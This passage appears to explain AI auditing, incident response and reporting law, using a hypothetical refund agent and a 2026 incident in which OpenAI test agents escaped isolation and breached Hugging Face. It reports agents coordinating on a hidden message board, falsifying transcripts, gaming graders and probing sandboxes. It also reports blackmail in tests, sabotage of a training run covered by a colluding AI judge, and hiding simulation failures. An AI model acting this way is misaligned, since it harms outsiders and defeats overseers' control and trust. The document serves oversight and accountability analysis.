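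Access to a model's internal workings helped less than one might expect. On the easiest versions to audit, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The investigator often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The change meant to promote honesty, for instance, made models admit to faults they didn't have. More access still seems worth having, because a more capable investigator might use it better and because auditors in an earlier study by Taylor, Black and colleagues couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from what the models wrote alone.

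The figures don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a harmless model, because all 56 versions had something to find and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour planted by brief training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops in other ways.

### How to read the result

How much a clean audit should reassure a buyer depends on how often the audit detects real problems. Suppose the refund company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model it is buying has a hidden harmful tendency, and the audit would detect such a tendency 58% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5% (0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9)). On the versions that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean audit would reduce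 the chance only to about 8%.

Running the same audit again may not help much. The 22.2% success rate is an average over behaviours that the investigator nearly always finds and others that it nearly always misses, and it would probably go on missing the latter. If each run instead had an independent 22.2% chance of success, five runs would find the tendency about 72% of the time.

Tests also become weaker when a model can tell that it is being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues note that researchers have already reproduced this ability in experimental models.

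Auditors can also exaggerate a failure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to switch the models off and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail, and removed the models' other options one by one until it occurred. A 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

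Aengus Lynch, lead author of the blackmail study, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like. That purpose is reasonable, but showing that a model can do something doesn't establish how often it will. If an auditor persuades the refund agent to pay a false claim on her 200th attempt, her report should mention the 199 failed attempts. She should also try the same claim without the persuasion, as a control.

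Sometimes an auditor should decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which lists the models the organisation has tested for deception and sabotage, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A buyer shouldn't treat that decision as either a pass or a failure.

People also have to check what automated auditors report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details, was wrong or was overconfident.

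### What no procedure can check

Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent, whether it would ever stop being corrigible.

He is concerned with agents that an attacker has modified. Developers could build in the ranked objectives described earlier, but an attacker might overwrite them. An auditor would then have to judge an agent that could contain anything.

Suppose an auditor had a program that could always correctly determine whether any given agent, in its given surroundings, could ever commit a violation. For any computer program P, someone could build an agent that runs P and commits a violation if and only if P finishes. The auditor's program could then be used on this agent to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that correctly for every P, so the auditor's program can't exist.

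For example, an attacker could make the refund agent check the even numbers greater than 2 one by one, and delete every account if it found one that wasn't the sum of two primes. To certify that this agent would never delete the accounts, an auditor would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has remained unproven since 1742.

Nayebi extends the result to several proposals in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems, such as by debating in front of a human judge. None of these proposals can guarantee safety for every agent over unlimited time.

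An auditor can still establish something about one particular system despite the theorem. If the company's servers reject every deletion order from the agent, the attacker's agent can't delete anything, however long it searches for its number. The auditor only has to examine the servers' permissions, which are much simpler than the agent.

Nayebi lists three responses to the theorem. People can restrict agents to types simple enough to check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents, but restricting the software around an agent, as in the server example, is often practical.

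Checking an agent becomes feasible if the auditor asks only whether the agent could commit a violation within a fixed number of steps. Nayebi gives conditions under which a randomized algorithm can check this with a small chance of error, in time that doesn't grow too quickly with the agent's size and the number of steps. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would show the auditor whether the agent was safe without revealing the model's internal parameters or customers' data.

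He considers such checks practical over thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of current tests in which people try to make models misbehave. One refund conversation might fit within that length. But passing a check of 1,000 steps gives no assurance about step 1,001, and an agent that an attacker had programmed to misbehave next month could pass today. If the auditor checks by running the agent repeatedly, runs without a violation only put an upper limit on the chance of one, as they do for refund errors.

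### Who audits the auditor

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the reasons for using outside assessors. An outside assessor who depends on the company can have the same problem. Suppose the refund company pays an auditor $100,000 a year and would replace her after an unfavourable report. If she would otherwise keep the contract for five more years, an honest report could cost her $500,000. The company could reduce this pressure by giving her a fixed term that it can't cut short or renew, or by letting its insurer choose the auditor.

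Suitable auditors may be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

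An auditor's competence is easier to test than her independence. The company can plant known errors in a copy of its log, as it does for its reviewers, and count how many she finds. Someone who audits models could examine the real model mixed in with several that have planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*. If she found 12 of 20, people would know roughly how far to trust a clean report.

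Auditors may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to answer them well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see the prompts that an outside evaluator used on its model. AVERI provided the evaluator's side of the pilot. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, and it argues that auditors need deep, secure access to information that developers don't publish.

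### Illinois's audit law

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

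Each of these developers must publish a safety framework. It must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The auditor then checks whether the developer complied.

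This is mainly an audit of procedures. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework set a high threshold for danger. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

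The public will see only a redacted summary of each audit, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full version. Officials with the full version can notice if a developer has redacted something merely because it was embarrassing. From January 2027, the Illinois law will also forbid developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance.

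Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the bill's final amendments made clear that it gives private citizens no right to sue. Civil penalties can reach $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins, so for many developers publicity may be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

### The embedded evaluators

AI companies have meanwhile begun to admit auditors voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted the evaluators to verify that a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman of OpenAI said this was "a great idea,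 and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Anthropic announced its first detailed terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

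Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels. An evaluator at the lowest level investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began at this level by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

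| | Illinois SB 315 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with the law, including the developer's safety framework | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
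| What can the developer keep from the public? | Redacted parts of the report | Narrowly defined passages, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential evidence, and some of what employees say |

Apollo's most restrictive term is that it can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers may at least learn that information is missing. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

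These arrangements don't match what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to any employees. Apollo can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other people. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes similar criticisms and adds that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property.

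The larger gap is that, as thezvi observes, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. They will examine models, training and safeguards in some depth, and may find serious problems there. But they are unlikely to discover, for example, that a manager skipped a required review to meet a release date.

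Employees are often the best source of that kind of information, but they may now be more reluctant to provide it. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaches of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who hear about them might avoid talking to an auditor. From 2028, SB 315 will forbid retaliation against whistleblowers.

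Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and will fund that work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. It also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with these financial ties could produce an honest report, but readers would have more reason to doubt a favourable one.

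Both companies can also change their minds. In September, they and other developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages the use of outside auditors, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. But if a developer ended an evaluator's access, the evaluator would have no legal right to regain it. A court can compel a company to hand over evidence. OpenAI may have to do so, because California sued it in the same week that it announced the agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

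None of these arrangements covers the refund company's own conduct. The company can ask its model's developer for the published reports and a list of what the auditors couldn't examine. It can also hire an auditor for its own agent, on better terms than most of the evaluators have, because it has fewer secrets to protect. It could let the auditor choose which decisions to read, interview any employee in private and send her full report to the insurer before any manager sees it.

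## Stopping and investigating an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authority. Unlike an auditor, who can choose what to examine and when, an incident investigator has to start with whatever evidence is left, sometimes while the system is still running. The investigator and her colleagues have to notice the incident, contain it, preserve the evidence, notify the people affected, reconstruct what happened, explain it and publish the findings. These steps overlap, and one can interfere with another. If the refund company reinstalled a faulty agent before copying its memory, it would contain the fault but destroy the best evidence of its cause.

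The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates each step. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a model built only for internal research on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online.

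| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting online without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal store of software packages, and take it offline |
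| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping its ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

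### Noticing

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software uses a language model to separate real signs of an intrusion from routine alerts, and it flagged the attack by connecting several such signs. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

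OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack ended and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The team that saw the message board in late May had identified the central problem. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as an ordinary security breach, repaired the package store and let the tests resume two days later.

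The responders on 27 June had also found the message board and traced it to ExploitGym. If they had stopped the tests then, and not resumed them until someone understood the agents' behaviour, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened. OpenAI's main failure was that it did not properly pass on and act on what its staff had already noticed.

The refund company can work out in advance how likely a fault must be before it stops its agent. An hour without the agent costs about $280 in staff time ($6,700 / 24), and an hour in which a fault misdirects every payment costs about $21,000. If an hour is long enough to check an alarm, pausing the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1.3%. The on-call staff at OpenAI had a similar choice, except that much of the potential harm would fall on outsiders. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity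 if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI also improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

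### Choosing how much to stop

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five groups of responses available to a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous after release. The refund company could adapt these for its agent.

| Correction | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Restrict some users | Block the accounts of customers who are exploiting a phrase that makes it approve any claim |
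| Limit how often people can use it | Accept no more than 100 claims an hour |
| Restrict its capabilities | Stop it reading customer records |
| Restrict its uses | Let it decide only claims below $20 |
| Shut it down | Withdraw it and give the work back to staff |

A narrow correction does less damage to customers who depend on the system, but it works only if the company knows what has gone wrong. If the company knows that one phrase causes the wrong approvals, it can keep the agent running for everyone who doesn't use that phrase. If it doesn't know why payments are going to the wrong accounts, it should stop all payments and restore the service gradually as it learns more.

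O'Brien and colleagues give two hypothetical cases that show the difference between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In the first, people misuse a model after its developer allows more requests per hour, so the developer restores the old limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers have learned to bypass a model's filters and could probably break into the approved accounts too, so the developer withdraws the model from everyone.

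Withdrawing a model gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. A developer that withdrew a widely used model today could break its customers' products and lose those customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to prepare by naming who can order a correction, reserving the right in their contracts to make one, and helping customers arrange a fallback. They also want software to trigger some corrections automatically, because a system can fail faster than a person can decide. The refund company's fallback is the staff who can still process refunds by hand.

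At OpenAI, about five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempt to stop the ExploitGym runs. In that time, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model or related models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. To stop a model completely, a company needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where each one runs.

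A developer that has published a model's weights can't make such a list. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. The developer has no accounts to block or connection to cut, and users can remove any filters it supplied. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer has the same problem if someone steals the weights of its private model.

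Developers' lack of control over open models sometimes helps defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers without anyone's permission. An attacker could also run an open model this way, so the developer has to do nearly all of the safety work before release, although a company that runs a copy can still switch off that copy.

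### Preserving the evidence

On 5 July, OpenAI saved the contents of its package store before rebuilding it. On 20 July, it preserved files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside service, then removed the files from public view. They contained credentials for Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to connect the two incidents. If OpenAI had deleted the files instead, it might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

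An investigator should copy evidence before the system under investigation can change it. OpenAI collected the main copy of the agents' messages on 20 July, but by 19 July the agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have edited or deleted them. The outside investigators thought significant changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. The refund company avoids this doubt if its agent can't edit its own log.

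Containing a model can make an incident harder to investigate. OpenAI encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it, so the outside investigators couldn't test how it behaved under different conditions. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. The refund agent is much less dangerous, and the company using it could keep a working copy, disconnected from the payment system, so an investigator could repeat the failed task.

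### Notifying the people affected

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, without waiting to find out who was responsible. It also reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. It admitted that it didn't know which model the attacker had used and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. People who may need to protect themselves should get this kind of notice early, even if it is incomplete.

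OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies' evidence matched, which established the connection nine days after the attack began. OpenAI told the public a day later, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

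OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face much earlier. On 26 May, 46 days before the attack, OpenAI's agents used credentials found on the internet to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the attack. A warning might not have prevented the July attack, in which agents found other exposed credentials, but Hugging Face would have known whom to contact.

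### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. It worked from logs of the agents' activity on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The logs showed what the agents had done but not why. Hugging Face used AI agents for much of the analysis, which it says took hours instead of days.

Investigators needed OpenAI's records for that. Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They mainly used a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as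 it worked. By matching the two, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

They also checked how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had only a little over 90% of the activity itself. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied most of the rest after they pointed out the gap, so an investigator shouldn't assume the first set of records she receives is complete.

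The AI agents that did much of the reading made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An investigator in their position could test the AI with planted events, as the refund company tests its auditor, and have a different model repeat the most important parts of the analysis.

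### Explaining it

OpenAI traces the attack partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. This is strong evidence of a connection, but agents also spent longer on hard tasks, which gave them more time to find the board. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. This estimate may be higher because the creators count a task as impossible if nobody can solve it through the intended flaw, even if an agent could get the answer another way.

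The accounts also differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many already had the right answer, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool that check. In its summary, OpenAI partly agrees and adds that its version of the test had no such check. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

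The difference affects what OpenAI should change, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. It might help more to tell agents accurately how the test works and to give them credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

A third disagreement is about whether the records are reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made the record show one action while it carried out another. All were small, obvious tests of the method, but more skilful falsification might have left no trace. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. Anyone using such transcripts as evidence would want to know which record the agents could change.

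The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, which helped slow the attack before OpenAI noticed it. They didn't examine how the models acquired this behaviour in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI responded. These weren't among the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to have investigated. OpenAI reports that one training run increasingly rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, but the joint investigation didn't test that explanation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks it could take weeks or months to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check the proposed remedies.

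OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without this being disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, has legal powers to investigate without a company's invitation.

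### Publishing the findings

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. Hugging Face first reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets". According to a later account, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that both companies revised their accounts, and argues that this is acceptable if they date each correction, so that readers can see what the company knew and when. If a company silently replaced its first account, readers would find it harder to judge whether it had acted soon enough.

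A published account should also identify the people whose decisions made the incident possible. DeBardeleben objects to saying the agents went "rogue", because they were still pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had told them to find and exploit flaws, reduced their tendency to refuse, and relied on barriers that failed.

Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped. The courts held that Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, could be convicted because he intended it to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to do damage. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a prosecution would be harder. A civil claim for negligence wouldn't require that intention, and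 the warning of 27 June would be useful evidence.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence quickly, partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own. A case in Australia took much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access.

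At least 44 of those 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, and the other 10 to 40 passed afterwards, depending on when in August it found out. OpenAI would have saved at most 40 days by reporting the access as soon as it knew, but could have saved all 84 by noticing it immediately.

Earlier detection would have given the portal's operators time to close the route, check whether anyone else had used it and warn anyone whose information was at risk, though it couldn't have undone the access. It would also have protected the evidence. A portal that keeps its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries more than three weeks before day 84. The access took place 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so detecting it sooner could also have given OpenAI another reason to stop the tests.

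After any serious incident, a company should search its older records for similar ones. If the refund company discovers that its agent sent one customer's order history to another, it should stop the agent from sending emails that same day. It should then check every email the agent has sent since it was last changed, because customers who received other misdirected emails may not have complained.

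### Duties to report an incident

Three laws would require some AI companies to tell a public authority about a serious incident.

| | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most advanced models | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| What triggers the duty? | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception by a model of its developer | Largely the same events as in California |
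| How soon? | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Who receives the report? | The authority in the member state where it happened | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
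| When does it apply? | In practice, with the delayed high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Article 73 wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because models being tested internally aren't high-risk systems on the EU market. Article 55 of the same act is a closer fit, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the research model behind most of the attack wasn't, so OpenAI could dispute whether the duty applied.

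SB 53 was in force, but nobody was killed or injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to defeat its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such deception. The agents had got round OpenAI's controls and tried to mislead an automatic grader, in a test designed to measure hacking. California could argue that this qualifies. OpenAI could answer that fooling a grader isn't the same as defeating its monitoring, and that the risk of catastrophe was no greater than before. The last point would be hard to defend because OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

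OpenAI told the public on 21 July what it had discovered on 20 July. Even if SB 53 applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. A report about what OpenAI's staff saw in late May or on 27 June would have been far more useful, but near misses like these are unlikely to trigger any of the three laws.

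The Medicare case is further from the scope of these laws. It happened outside the EU, and access to a portal isn't enough under California's or New York's definition unless it led to one of the listed harms or involved the kind of deception the definition covers. If a duty had applied, reporting on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline even if OpenAI had found out on 31 August. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California or New York, which these laws would not have required to tell Australia.

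All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the first 44 days. They may even give companies a reason not to look carefully for incidents. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents, or by starting the deadlines when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. They could also require developers to tell the victim directly.

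None of the three laws is likely to apply to the refund company. If its agent exposes the personal data of customers in the EU, the GDPR generally requires the company to tell a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and to tell the customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The company can't do either if only the model's developer knows what happened, so it should ask for a contract that requires the developer to report, within a fixed time, any incident that could affect its agent or its customers' data, including near misses.

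## Making the findings change later behaviour

Suppose the refund company's investigation finds that its agent sent one customer's order history to another because it copied the address from an old message. The company can compensate the first customer, report the breach and discipline the manager who let the agent read old messages. But the agent will make the same mistake again unless someone changes the agent or what it can access.

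### Who bears the penalty

DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". An employee deciding whether to break a rule knows she could lose her job or professional standing. When an AI system makes the decision, penalties reach the firm and its staff, but the system itself has no job or standing to lose. Engineers can fix the product afterwards by retraining the system or switching it off, but this doesn't deter rule-breaking the way the threat of dismissal does.

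In his example, a laboratory asks an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong with the physics. A scientist might be tempted to do the same, but she knows a colleague may find out. The agent might predict as accurately as she would that the change will hide the problem, and still make it because its objective rewards finished runs.

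The asymmetry matters less for honest mistakes. A reviewer who misreads a photograph at the end of a long shift isn't weighing her chances of dismissal, so a harsher penalty wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Many of the refund agent's ten daily errors are probably like this. Deterrence would be more useful against shortcuts, such as refusing every complicated claim to meet a speed target.

DeBardeleben thinks holding firms responsible is only part of the answer. He points out that liability determines who pays after a failure, but something still has to stop the agent when it is about to take a bad action, and the firm has to build that safeguard beforehand. He partly agrees with the argument that firms' responsibility is enough because people have learned to rely on autopilots and medical devices without punishing them, and he doesn't want to turn models into legal persons.

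On balance, the autopilot comparison supports him. Manufacturers respond to their liability by testing autopilots, limiting what they can do and letting pilots disconnect them. If AI companies did the equivalent, it wouldn't matter much that the model had nothing to lose. Whether they will depends on how strong their liability is, which is weakest where a company can't pay for the harm or victims can't trace it back to the company.

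### Separating the proposer, the approver and the auditor

DeBardeleben's remedy is that the process that proposes an action must not be its only approver and auditor. For account deletions, the refund company could divide the work like this:

- The agent proposes a deletion.
- A second program, which has no target for the number of claims it closes, compares the proposal with the customer's original request.
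- A person approves or rejects it.
- A third program, which can do nothing else, moves the account to 30-day storage.
- An auditor later reads the whole sequence, including the rejected proposals.

The auditor's task differs from the approver's because some problems are visible only across many decisions. If the agent asks for slightly more access each week, each request might look reasonable to the approver, but the auditor would see that the agent can now read far more than it could in January.

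Separating the agent from its checker helps only if they make different mistakes. If the agent proposes a wrong deletion every 25 days, a checker that catches 90% of them would let one through every 250 days. If the checker is a copy of the same model and would make half of the same mistakes, it would catch at most 45% of the errors, and a wrong deletion would get through about every 45 days.

Different models can also share a disposition. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge that reviewed the record agreed with the objection, so it declined to report the agent. He would therefore use different models as reviewers, give them different information and objectives, and rotate their roles where practical.

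He doesn't measure how much any of this reduces harm, and he accepts that it can fail. One misleading document could fool every component that reads it, and an attacker who controls a shared tool could compromise them all. The separation makes it harder for one faulty component to cause harm unnoticed, much as separating duties does among human staff.

### Giving a system something to lose

If the problem is that an AI system has nothing to lose, developers could try training it to value something, such as its reputation or continued operation, and then threatening to take that away.

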